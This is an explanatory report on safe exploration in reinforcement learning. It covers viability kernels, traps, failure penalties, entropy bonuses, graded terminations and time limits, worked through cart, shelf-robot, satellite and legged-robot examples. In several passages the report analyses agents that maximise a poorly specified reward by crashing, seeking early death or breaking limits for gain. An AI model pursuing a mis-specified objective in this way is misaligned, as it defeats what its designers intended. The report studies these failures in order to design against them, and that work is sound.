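# How Learning Agents Explore When Limits Are Unknown and Failure Ends the Run

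## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a number that scores it, and adjusts its behaviour. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on present information in order to learn from the results. A bad experiment in a video game loses a few points, but one that crashes a robot helicopter ends the learning. Safe exploration is learning in which the agent's behaviour satisfies its constraints during the learning as well as afterwards.

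### A cart and an edge

A learning agent drives a cart along a straight track towards an edge whose position the agent does not know. The brakes can slow the cart by at most 2 m/s². A vehicle at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so at 4 m/s the cart needs 4 metres. If it is moving at 4 m/s with only 3 metres of track left, it will go over the edge however the agent brakes, even though the cart is still on the track and its brakes work.

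The state of the cart is everything about its present situation that affects what happens next, which here means its distance from the edge and its speed. An action is an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s². A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed, such as "brake fully whenever the speed exceeds 3 m/s". After each action the agent receives a numerical reward. Say the cart earns one point for every second it spends within ten metres of the edge, so the reward is in the same place as the danger. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

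The agent tries to maximise the return, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. One point per second for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 points at γ = 0.99 and only 10 at γ = 0.9. If a fall does nothing except end the run, the cart with γ = 0.9 can lose at most 10 points by falling, so a fairly small gain can justify the risk. Designers therefore often add a termination penalty, a negative reward for ending the run in failure, on top of the future rewards the agent loses.

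*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines two terms that most of the rest of this report depends on. The failure set contains the states that count as failure and end the run. For the cart, these are all the states beyond the edge. The viability kernel contains all states from which some sequence of available actions avoids failure for ever. A cart moving towards the edge is inside the kernel if its distance from the edge is at least v²/2a, and outside it otherwise. A system that leaves the kernel cannot return, because any state from which it could return would still be in the kernel. Roboticists already had a name for the states outside the kernel, *Inevitable collision states*. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) works through almost the same example as the cart and points out that this region grows with the square of the speed, and that at a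 standstill it is no larger than the obstacle.

The kernel depends on what the agent can do as well as where the edge is. The distances below are those the cart needs to stop.

| Strongest braking | At 2 m/s | At 4 m/s | At 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 1 m | 4 m | 9 m |
| 1 m/s² | 2 m | 8 m | 18 m |

Six metres from the edge, a cart with brakes of 2 m/s² is still viable at 4.9 m/s, but with brakes of 1 m/s² it cannot stop in time above 3.5 m/s. Tightening the bounds on an agent's actions can remove states from the viability kernel but never add any, because any plan the agent can carry out under tight bounds can also be carried out under loose ones. Weaker brakes shrink the kernel, but a weaker motor leaves it unchanged because the cart never needs forward thrust to stay off the edge.

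Suppose the track also has a ditch across it, with sides too steep for the cart to climb. A cart at the bottom can sit there indefinitely without failing, so the ditch lies inside the viability kernel, but the cart will never earn another point. A method that keeps an agent viable may therefore still let it drive into the ditch. The ditch is a trap, meaning a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it enters and in which it does worse than it could have done outside. LaValle's example is a car with no reverse gear in a dead-end alley, which can avoid a collision by stopping but can never get out. A wreck is also a trap, since theorists usually model a finished run as a state that leads only to itself.

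If a padded buffer replaced the edge and the ditch were filled in, the cart could get from any state to any other. An environment with this property is called ergodic, and no mistake in it is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption even though it rarely holds in problems of practical interest.

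### What the agent may not know

The cart's approach can be dangerous when any of three things is unknown. The first is where the limit lies. The second is how the cart's actions affect its motion, which may be uncertain if, for instance, the track is wet and the brakes are worse than their rating. The third is how much harm a violation would do, since the drop could be ten centimetres or a hundred metres.

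Authors usually assume some of these are known and leave the others open. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent knows where each move will take it but must learn which states are safe, and it accepts a new state only if it can get there and back through safe ones. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026), the agent knows the constraint but must learn the dynamics. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies unknown cost, where the expected loss from a single action can be infinite.

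No agent can start from complete ignorance and be sure of never failing. If it can learn that a state is fatal only by entering it, it learns too late. García and Fernández conclude that the agent needs some knowledge from outside its own trials. Yang and colleagues prove that the region in which an agent may safely move can grow only if data from inside the region carry information about what lies outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. The cart gets such information if the ground begins to sag some way before the edge, but not if the ground is perfectly flat up to a sheer drop.

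Suppose the cart measures the sag and infers, with 95 per cent probability, that the edge lies between 28 and 34 metres along the track. These figures are confidence bounds, the limits within which an unknown quantity lies with a stated probability, given the data. With brakes of 2 m/s² and a speed of 4 m/s, the cart can show that it will stop in time from any point up to the 24-metre mark. An agent's safe set is the set of states that it can currently show, with stated confidence, to respect the constraints. If the brakes are uncertain as well, and may deliver anything from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², a cautious cart must allow 5.3 metres to stop and start braking by about the 22.7-metre mark. Better measurements of the edge or the brakes enlarge the safe set. Full braking is the backup policy here, a policy already known to be safe, to which the agent returns when exploring further is too risky.

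### Restarts, single lives and budgets

In the usual experiment, when the cart falls, the experimenter puts it back at the start and learning continues, so a fall ends only that run. Much of what reinforcement learning has achieved relies on this arrangement, usually in a simulator. Yang and colleagues see no need for safe exploration in simulators, but they consider it necessary on real machines, for which good simulators are scarce. Their model still lets the experimenter choose the starting state, but once a run has begun, nobody may stop it just before the edge.

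Without restarts, learning gets harder even when nothing in the environment is deadly. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares agents that learned the same simulated tasks with and without resets. After training on a salad-making task, the agent that had resets solved 12 per cent of the test tasks, and the one trained in a single long lifetime solved none. The second agent had often become stuck in corners of the map or in areas with no resources. Resets rescue agents from such places as well as from fatal mistakes. Twelve per cent is also a poor score, so this result is weak evidence about how large the handicap is.

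An agent with only one life may still be able to recover from its mistakes. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give an agent data from a related environment and then one long trial in an altered one, with no human help. Their motivating example is a rescue robot in a collapsed building. But they assume that the agent can get out of every state except success, so it can recover from any mistake. The problem is harder when the agent has one life and some mistakes are permanent.

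An agent with a finite budget can survive each loss on its own and still be ruined by their total. Ruin means that the budget reaches zero and the agent must stop. Suppose the cart starts with 20 units of charge, uses one unit per metre, and can recharge only at the start of the track. Twelve metres out, it has 8 units left and needs 12 to get back, so its battery will run out whatever it does. This is viability again, with the remaining charge as part of the state and an empty battery as the failure set. A laboratory that can afford five broken carts also has a finite budget, counted in crashes.

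### No violations, few violations, or a low average

Authors also differ over what "safe" should mean when outcomes are random. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collect seven formal definitions in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and three standards cover most of what follows. The strictest requires the agent to stay within the limit at every step with probability 1. A joint chance constraint requires the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during the run to be at most some small number. A constraint on expected cumulative cost assigns a cost to each violation and requires the total, averaged over runs, to stay below a threshold.

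Two agents can average the same number of violations per run but have very different probabilities of a violation. Suppose one cart spends a single step in a forbidden strip in every run, while another avoids the strip in 99 runs out of 100 but spends 100 steps there in the remaining one. Both average one forbidden step per run, but the probability of a violation is 100 per cent for the first cart and 1 per cent for the second. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of visits, so a designer who caps the expected number also caps the probability. The two quantities are equal when a violation ends the run, because each run can then contain at most one.

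A probability of failure also needs a stated period. A 1 per cent chance of falling in each run gives about an 87 per cent chance of at least one fall over 200 training runs.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that requiring zero violations would rule out every policy in most environments, because some very unlikely sequence of events breaks the system whatever the agent does. They instead ask for a policy that can return the agent to its starting point with a probability the user sets. They also show that states can't simply be divided into safe and unsafe when outcomes are random. If the cart has a one in a hundred chance of sliding over the side each time it crosses an icy patch, a policy that crosses once is 99 per cent safe and one that keeps crossing forever is certain to fail, though both use the same states and actions. Yang and colleagues can require zero violations because their environments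 are deterministic and their agent plans for every outcome its model allows, however improbable.

### Why textbook exploration assumes recoverable mistakes

The simplest exploration rule in the textbooks is ε-greedy, which takes the action that currently looks best, except that with a small probability ε it takes one at random. Suppose the cart chooses twice a second between full braking, coasting and full acceleration, and is 5 metres from the edge at 4 m/s. Braking keeps it viable. If it coasts for half a second, it has 3 metres left but needs 4 to stop, so coasting is fatal, and so is accelerating. With ε = 0.1, the chance of a fatal choice is about 6.7 per cent, even if braking already looks best. A cart that passes through this state once in each of 50 approaches has about a 3 per cent chance of surviving them all.

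The other common rule is to be optimistic about untried actions. R-MAX, a well-known algorithm of this type, assumes that any action it hasn't tested enough earns the largest possible reward, and plans accordingly. A cart that has never been past the 25-metre mark will therefore go there on purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) states that neither rule does anything to avoid danger, and adds that exploration that follows a coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions.

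These rules rest on an argument about regret, the reward a learner loses by having to learn. Theorists measure regret against a reference policy, here the best policy for someone who already knows the environment. Where mistakes are recoverable, an untested action may be as good as the agent optimistically assumed, and then trying it loses nothing. If the action is worse, the agent loses a limited amount of reward once or a few times before it learns this. With finitely many things to test, the total loss is limited, so the average loss per step approaches zero over a long enough life. According to *Learning When Not to Learn*, most algorithms with proven regret bounds work this way, trying everything and making up the losses later.

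A single irreversible choice can invalidate the argument. Suppose a cart reaches a fork in the track where one branch leads to a place that gives one point per step forever, the other leads to a drop, and nothing marks which is which. A cart that always goes left does perfectly if the left branch is the rewarding one, but otherwise it falls behind the best policy by one point per step. Choosing by coin toss falls behind by half a point per step on average in either case. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar pair of environments to show that, for any policy, regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

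One can avoid this result by judging the agent only on how well it does from its current situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that an agent that has entered a hell where all actions are equally bad then counts as successful, because nothing it could do there would be better. That seems a poor thing to guarantee. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) also proves, under one assumption about the true environment, that an agent that meets such a standard in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

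A cautious agent can learn more than an unconstrained one. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre map of Mars, where it could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured learning by how much 15,000 steps reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's height map. An optimistic explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. Explorers that had to keep a return route open with probability 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70 scored 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975 respectively. The constrained explorers learned more when allowed more risk, but all of them learned more than the unconstrained one. These results come from a single simulated area with many craters, though Moldovan and Abbeel found the same advantage over plain exploration in randomly generated grid worlds.

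### Early work

Moldovan and Abbeel based their 2012 work on how people explore: a novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by switching off. They formalised this habit as returnability, the requirement that the agent can still get home. They proved that deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known, and offered a stricter condition that a computer can check. In 2015 García and Fernández sorted existing methods into two groups. The first changes what the agent maximises, by adding a worst-case criterion, a risk term or a constraint. The second changes how the agent explores, often with the help of a mentor, a person or program that can advise the agent or act for it when asked. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduced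 a wider audience to safe exploration as one of a handful of practical research problems, and described it as arguably the most studied of them. Engineers at the time usually hard-coded rules to prevent failures, such as making a helicopter gain height whenever it came too near the ground. According to the paper, such rules work when there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all, but probably no one could write enough of them for an agent running a power grid.

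## How large a penalty must be to keep a robot off a ledge

Engineers who cannot write a rule for every danger can penalize the agent for failing and let it learn to avoid the penalty. This is common in reinforcement learning, but designers have mostly chosen the size of the penalty by rule of thumb. If the penalty is too small, an agent can earn more reward by crashing than by carrying on.

### When crashing is the best policy

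Ending a run sets every later reward to zero, which hurts the agent only if those rewards would have added up to more than zero. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal 100 steps away, which is a common way to encourage speed, and its discount factor is 0.99. Its total discounted reward for the journey is −(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹), or −(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), which is about −63.4. If the robot can drive off a ledge straight away with no penalty, it scores 0 by doing so, and that is the best policy. Crashing at once is still best with a termination penalty of 60, but with a penalty of 64 the robot does better to make the journey. When the penalty is too small, a learning algorithm that sends the robot off the ledge has correctly solved the problem it was given, though a designer watching may suspect a fault in the algorithm.

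A prize at the goal lowers the required crash penalty by less than the prize's full value, because the prize is discounted over the 100 steps it takes to reach the goal. A prize of 100 points is worth 36.6 at the start, so the crash penalty must still exceed 26.8. Moving the goal further away raises this threshold, but never above 100, the robot's total discounted loss if it never arrives.

The designer could instead add one point to every step's reward. The robot then has no reason to crash, but no reason to hurry either, because every step scores zero and a robot that never arrives does as well as one that takes the shortest route. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only when the agent cannot affect how long the run lasts. (Shifts of this kind can even make AIXI, an idealised general-purpose learner, seek death or avoid it.)

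### A robot on a shelf

In that example the crash is immediate. More often, failure becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. The cart at 4 m/s with 3 metres of track left can no longer stop in time, but under full braking it stays on the track for another second. Massiani and colleagues studied the effect of this delay in *Safe Value Functions*, whose final version appeared in 2023, and one of their examples is about as simple as possible.

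A robot drives back and forth along a shelf at a fixed speed. If it crosses the ledge at one end, it falls at a constant speed and breaks when it reaches the floor. It loses one point per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. The reward is wrong on purpose, since the robot gains one point per unit of time while it falls. Breaking ends the run and incurs a penalty p.

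Time is continuous here, so the agent discounts a reward that arrives after time t by a factor of e^(−t/τ), where τ is the discount time. A reward that arrives after time τ keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and an agent with a small τ gives little weight to distant rewards.

Massiani and colleagues compare two problems. In the constrained problem, the agent maximises its return G among policies that never fail from any viable state. In the penalised problem, it may use any policy and maximises G − pρ, where p is the penalty and ρ is the discounted risk, which equals e^(−t/τ) for a run that fails at time t and zero for a run that never fails. Ordinary learning algorithms can handle only the penalised problem, so the designer wants to know which values of p give both problems the same solutions.

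Optimal policies stay inside the viability kernel if every state outside it has a lower value than every state inside it. If one policy leaves the kernel, and another copies it until just before that moment and then stays inside, both collect the same rewards up to the border. The second policy then continues from a state with a higher value, so leaving never earns more reward overall. When time moves in discrete steps, the comparison must also include the reward for the step that crosses the border.

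A penalty can bring this condition about as long as the agent cannot postpone failure indefinitely. Massiani and colleagues assume that from any state outside the kernel, failure follows within some maximum time T. Discounting then shrinks the penalty by a factor of e^(−T/τ) at most, so a designer who raises p can push the value of every unviable state as low as necessary. The value of staying safe does not change, because a safe policy never pays the penalty. It follows that there is a finite threshold,

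p* = (Rτ − V) · e^(T/τ) − Rτ,

where R is the highest reward per unit of time outside the kernel and V is the value of the worst viable state under the best safe policy. With any penalty above p*, the best policy for the penalised problem is safe and is also the best of the safe policies. The function that gives the best attainable return from each state is called the value function, and Massiani and colleagues call it a safe value function when it has this property.

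In general the formula may give a larger penalty than necessary, but it is exact for the shelf. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discount time of 1, the trip from the ledge to the far end takes 5 units of time and loses 0.99 points after discounting. A fall that lasts 1 unit earns 0.63 points, so falling is better by 1.62 points before the penalty. The penalty comes at the end of the fall, one discount time later, and is discounted to 37 per cent of its value, so p must exceed 1.62/0.37, or about 4.4. If the fall lasts 3 units, falling is better by 1.94 points before the penalty, and the penalty is discounted to 5 per cent, so p must exceed 39.

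The formula gives the following thresholds for the same shelf.

| Discount time | Fall lasts 1 | Fall lasts 3 | Fall lasts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 403 | about 22,000 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 39 | 295 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 17 |

The threshold grows exponentially with the ratio of the falling time to the discount time. A slower fall requires a heavier penalty because the agent weighs the penalty from the ledge, and it discounts a later crash more. Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the threshold a great deal when the fall is long, but only up to a point when the fall is short. In the column for a fall of 1, the threshold reaches its lowest value, about 4.2, near a discount time of 1.5 and then rises again, because a far-sighted robot also gives more weight to the disadvantage of crossing the shelf. A designer cannot choose the discount time for safety alone, since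 it also determines which behaviour is best.

A smaller penalty would be enough if the robot received it as it left the ledge, because discounting would not shrink it. With a discount time of 1, a penalty of 2 would be enough however long the fall lasted. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one failure leads to another, designers should penalise the earlier one. For a walking robot, that means penalising a tilt from which it cannot recover instead of the impact.

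Ideally, designers would apply the penalty at the border of the viability kernel, but they rarely know exactly where that is. They can instead penalise the earliest sign of failure they recognise, but if that sign sometimes appears in viable states, they will also penalise safe behaviour.

The assumption about T often fails in the smooth equations that engineers use to control machines, because these equations imply that some doomed states take arbitrarily long to fail. The formula then gives no finite threshold. Massiani and colleagues reply that such equations are useful for control but wrong about the last moments before failure. A standard model of walking implies that some stumbles take infinitely many steps to end in a fall, which does not match experience. A model of landing honeybees implies that the bee keeps slowing as it approaches and never touches down, but real bees land because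 their legs reach the surface first. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend on a property of the real machine that the engineer's model may leave out.

### Three rewards for one satellite

Rewards that look sensible can cause the same trouble as the shelf robot's. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that moves towards or away from a planet and has a weak thruster. It fails if it crashes, which happens at distance 1 from the planet, or loses radio contact, which happens at distance 15. Its task is to settle at distance 10, where the forces on it balance. They divided the possible distances and speeds into a grid of 401 by 301 points and computed the values by brute force, with a discount factor of 0.6 per one-second step.

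At first, the satellite earned one point at the balance point and nothing anywhere else. Any positive penalty was enough to keep it from crashing. It hardly needed one, because it could reach the balance point from every viable state and earned nothing on the way to a crash.

Rewards this sparse give a learner little information, so designers usually add intermediate ones, which is called reward shaping. Massiani and colleagues tried a reward of one point whenever the distance was between 9 and 11, whatever the speed. A satellite that moves through this band too fast to stop still collects points before it is lost, and the penalty had to rise to 111 before the value function was safe everywhere. They also tried a reward that subtracted one point for moving at a speed of 2 or more, plus the square of the thrust. Some viable satellites then lose points repeatedly while they slow down, and the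 threshold was 136. Both thresholds are high partly because the agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.6 per second, so a penalty five seconds away counts for only 8 per cent of its full value.

These cases show that adding reward inside the viability kernel or subtracting it outside never raises the threshold, but doing the reverse may. A reward for being near the goal often applies outside the kernel too, because "near" usually refers to position, while viability also depends on speed.

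A designer can also ignore the task and give zero reward everywhere apart from the failure penalty. With any positive penalty, the value is then negative at every unviable state and zero at every viable one, so its sign identifies the viability kernel. The kernel is much harder to identify when the reward includes other negative terms. With the speed penalty, the value that separates viable from unviable states lies between −4.54 and −4.53, which nobody would guess in advance.

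### When a little risk is allowed

A large enough penalty can make an agent avoid all risk. But if the designer is willing to accept a small risk in exchange for more reward, a penalty may be unable to represent that preference, as Massiani and colleagues show with a two-state example.

The agent starts in a state where it can stay for no reward or take a risky action that earns a point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of at most 0.01. Let θ be the probability that the agent takes the risky action. Massiani and colleagues calculate that the return and the risk both equal 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

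With a penalty p, the agent maximises 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The best policy always takes the risk when p is below 10, because the bracket is positive, and never takes it when p is above 10. At exactly 10 the expression is zero for every θ, so a policy that is certain to fail scores the same as the permitted one. No value of p makes the agent prefer a probability of 0.1.

When some risk is allowed, the best policy usually has to randomise, mixing a dangerous, high-reward action with a safe, low-reward one in the right proportion. For an agent that only maximises a sum of rewards, randomising lowers the expected total unless the actions are exactly tied, in which case every proportion gives the same total. The strong duality theorem guarantees that at the right penalty at least one of the tied policies respects the limit, but a learning algorithm may find one that does not. Methods for constrained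 Markov decision processes, which include the limit on expected cost in the problem itself, typically rely on the assumption that the solution they find is acceptable.

This matters even to a designer who would prefer no risk, because the theorem about p* covers only deterministic machines. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to machines with disturbances if there are states from which some policy avoids failure under every possible disturbance. If there are no such states, some risk is unavoidable, and they expect penalties to distort the policy. If Moldovan and Abbeel are right that most environments contain no such states, the result applies to a robot on a dry shelf in a quiet laboratory but not to a cart that may hit ice.

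### What changes when the agent has to learn

The threshold p* applies to the best policy, which an agent has only once it has finished learning. It doesn't limit how often the agent fails before then. The shelf robot receives the penalty only after it falls, so raising p from 39 to 39,000 does nothing to prevent the first fall. A penalty alone therefore suits a simulator or a robot that is cheap to replace, but it does not make exploration safe.

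The theorem also assumes exact values, whereas most modern agents estimate them with a neural network. The estimates on the two sides of the kernel's border then affect each other, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough. They also warn that an oversized penalty, harmless in theory, can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble in practice. For example, a network that has to output −10,000 just past the ledge and −1 just before it will tend to give the safe side too low a value. An error of 1 per cent in the large number is also much larger than the difference between a good route along the shelf and a bad one. An agent that loses 10,000 points in each of its first few experiments may learn to stand still.

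The smallest sufficient penalty is probably best, but designers seldom know the quantities in the formula well enough to compute it. Some algorithms start with a small penalty and adjust it as they go. Penalties chosen by rule of thumb can also work well. In a 2019 benchmark cited by Massiani and colleagues, Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that penalty methods kept simulated robots within their constraints better than an algorithm designed for constrained problems.

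### Agents with a bonus for randomness

Several popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, reward the agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing the task. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a number called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) examines how this bonus affects the finite threshold.

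With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty completely rules out fatal actions. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/temperature), which is never zero. Suppose there are two actions and the fatal one is worth 10 points less. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the fatal action about once in 22,000 choices. At a temperature of 5, it does so 12 per cent of the time. For any fixed penalty, some temperature is high enough to make the agent unsafe, so a designer who raises the temperature must raise the penalty too.

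A finite penalty can still provide a weaker guarantee. For any probability the designer chooses, however small, a large enough finite penalty keeps the policy's probability of taking each fatal action at or below that level. A large enough finite penalty also makes the policy's most likely action safe in every viable state. After training, the designer can therefore switch off the randomness and have the robot always take its most likely action, as many people already do.

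The entropy bonus also tends to keep a safe agent away from cliffs. On a grid, such an agent has three usable moves next to a cliff instead of four, so it can collect less entropy there. In their 2025 paper, Massiani and colleagues tested this effect on a simulated pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tips past 90 degrees, with a penalty of 90 for failure. The reward draws the pendulum towards a lean of 40 degrees, which its motor is too weak to hold. They trained policies without disturbances, then tested them by always taking the most likely action and adding random noise to the motor, whose commands range from −2 to 2. With noise of up to 1.0, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16 per cent of test runs, and those trained at 0.2 did so in 96 per cent. With noise of up to 1.6, policies trained at 0.2 avoided failure in 20 per cent of runs, and those trained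 at 0.9 did so in 100 per cent.

As a trade-off, the pendulum leaned less far towards its target. At high temperatures, some training runs produced a simulated one-legged hopper that avoided falling by standing still, and so failed its task. The hopper's results also varied widely between runs. Its penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in the list of settings. Massiani and colleagues proved the results about penalties, but the link between the bonus and resistance to noise is so far an experimental finding.

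In the pendulum and hopper tests, a failure ended the run, so the agent could collect no more entropy bonus. This loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature, so the designer needs to add less. On the cliff, a fallen agent stayed at the bottom and kept collecting the bonus, so the explicit penalty alone had to deter falls.

### Ending the reward by degrees

A walking robot may have dozens of limits, such as those on the torque and speed of each joint and the force on each foot. A designer could set a penalty for each, but would then have dozens of numbers to tune. Ending the run at any violation avoids the tuning but tends to prevent learning, because an untrained robot breaks some limit almost all the time and never reaches the rewards it needs to learn to walk.

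*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", makes termination a matter of degree. At each step, the method calculates a termination probability δ from the size of the violation and multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. For a single limit, δ is the size of the violation divided by a running average of the largest recent violations, capped at 1 and multiplied by a maximum probability that the designer sets. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by a quarter of that average and the maximum is 0.25, δ is about 0.06. One such step reduces the current and later rewards by about 6 per cent, and ten in a row reduce later rewards by almost half. When the robot breaks several limits at once, the method uses the largest δ. The simulation continues after a violation, so the robot can learn how to recover.

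Dividing by the average of recent violations keeps the signal useful as the robot improves. Early in training, only large violations produce a large δ. Later, the average has shrunk, so a small excess produces a larger δ than it did before. Chane-Sane and colleagues set the maximum δ to 1 for limits that the robot should never break, such as those on knocks to its knees or body. For the other limits, they raised the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which left the robot free to experiment at first.

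Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot, Solo-12, under more than 60 limits and compared several methods on flat ground, averaging the results over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time spent over a torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End the reward at any violation | 0 | no usable policy |
| Graded termination, maximum of 1 for every limit | 0 | no usable policy |
| N-P3O, which adds penalties to the learning objective | 593.2 | 8% |
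| Graded termination, mixed maximums | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The trained policies also took a real Solo-12 up stairs, across a slope and over a high obstacle. All the training took place in simulation, so violations during it damaged no hardware. The method reduced violations of the torque limit to 0.5 per cent but did not eliminate them.

Other robotics groups have adopted this termination rule. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) applies it to robots that both walk and handle objects. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses it for catching tumbling objects. That paper explains that dividing each violation by its usual size makes newtons comparable with radians, and that taking the largest δ instead of a sum lets a designer add a limit without retuning the others.

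*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that taking the largest has a drawback too, because a robot already breaking one limit badly gets no extra penalty for breaking others less badly. The paper also observes that under soft limits the best policy will generally still commit some violations, whenever they gain more reward than they lose. Suppose a robot earns a point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so that its future is worth about 100 points. A violation with a δ of 0.01 loses it about one point. If the violation also gains it two points, the best policy commits the violation every time.

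The method also depends on rewards that are not negative, which Chane-Sane and colleagues assume from the start. If the robot loses a point per step, a rule that shrinks its future rewards when it breaks a limit also shrinks its losses, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. This is a milder form of the incentive that made the robot jump off the ledge. The fix they cite is to add a constant to every reward.

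Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out the effect of adding a constant κ to every reward. In their model, a run stops at a random time, with a 1 per cent chance at each step if the discount factor is 0.99, and each violation may end the agent's life before then. The constant adds κ times the probability of surviving to the stopping time, and changes nothing else in the objective. A constant bonus therefore rewards survival, and by the same algebra a constant penalty of one point per step rewards dying early.

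Milosevic and colleagues also show that methods of this kind solve a problem that sets a minimum probability of survival, not a limit on total violation. Suppose the chance of continuing after a violation of size c is e^(−c). A policy whose violations add up to 10 in every run survives with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and one whose violations add up to 1,000 has practically no chance. The two probabilities are almost equal, though the second policy's total violation is a hundred times larger. The paper proves that, even with two states and two actions, the survival probability can stay fixed while total violation grows without limit. It recommends a survival constraint for limits that apply at each moment, such as the strain on a joint, and a budget for quantities that add up, such as fuel. In the main experiment, a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, the reward is 1 minus the effort,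 so it already includes a constant reward for survival. The researchers report that one of their algorithms matched the realism of the reference method's gait and produced its best gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the reference.

### Time limits

Chane-Sane and colleagues cut off the reward while the simulation continues. At a time limit, the experimenter should do the opposite and stop the simulation but still count the rewards that the agent would have gone on to earn. The two are easy to confuse because many programs record both kinds of ending in the same way. The pendulum runs in *Viability of Future Actions* ended when the pendulum tipped past 90 degrees or after 200 steps, and only tipping past 90 degrees is a failure.

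Treating a time limit as a failure distorts the values an agent learns. Most algorithms estimate the value of a state as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, a step known as bootstrapping. After a real failure, the value of the next state is zero. If the program also enters zero at a time limit, the agent learns that a good state was worthless. For a robot that earns a point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the shelf is worth 100 points. If every run stops after 200 steps and the robot cannot tell how much time is left, its estimate settles at about 67, so it underestimates the loss from a fall by about a third. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the estimated value of the next state when a run ends for any reason other than a true termination. The method is also useful when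 a designer ends a run early because the agent has reached a part of the task it already knows well.

When rewards are negative, treating time limits as failures can hide a crash penalty that is too small. A robot that loses a point per step and has no goal within reach should expect to lose 100 points if it carries on. If the program treats a 200-step time limit as a failure, the robot estimates a loss of only 67 points, so a crash penalty of 80 keeps it on the shelf. If someone lengthens the runs to 1,000 steps, the estimated loss rises to 91 points, more than the crash penalty, and the robot learns to jump.

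Agents that cannot see the time often still perform fairly well. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some time limits, such as the usual five minutes in Atari games, are so long that agents hardly ever reach them, and that in other tasks the observations contain clues to how much time has passed.

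## General-purpose learners in environments that can destroy them

The threshold p* applies to an agent that has finished learning. An agent that is still learning must decide whether to try actions that might destroy it, using only its own estimate of the risk.

### One untried action

Suppose an agent has a familiar action that pays r points per step forever and another action that it has never tried. It expects the new action to kill it with probability p and otherwise to pay R points per step forever, where R is greater than r. Death ends the run and incurs a termination penalty P. If the discount factor is γ, the familiar action is worth r/(1 − γ) and the new one is worth (1 − p)R/(1 − γ) − pP. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging shows that the new action is worth trying only if

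p < (R − r)/(R + (1 − γ)P).

With R = 1, r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that faces no penalty should accept any risk of death below 0.5. A penalty of 100 lowers that limit to 0.25, and a penalty of 1,000 to about 0.045. Making the agent refuse risks above one in a million requires a penalty of about 50 million, and no finite penalty makes it refuse every risk.

The formula is only an illustration, since it gives the agent a single choice and exact values for R and p. A learner in an unfamiliar environment has no record of deaths from which to estimate p, so its estimate must come from its initial beliefs. Theorists have used AIXI, the idealised learner mentioned in the previous section, to study how much depends on those beliefs.

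### AIXI and the missing probability

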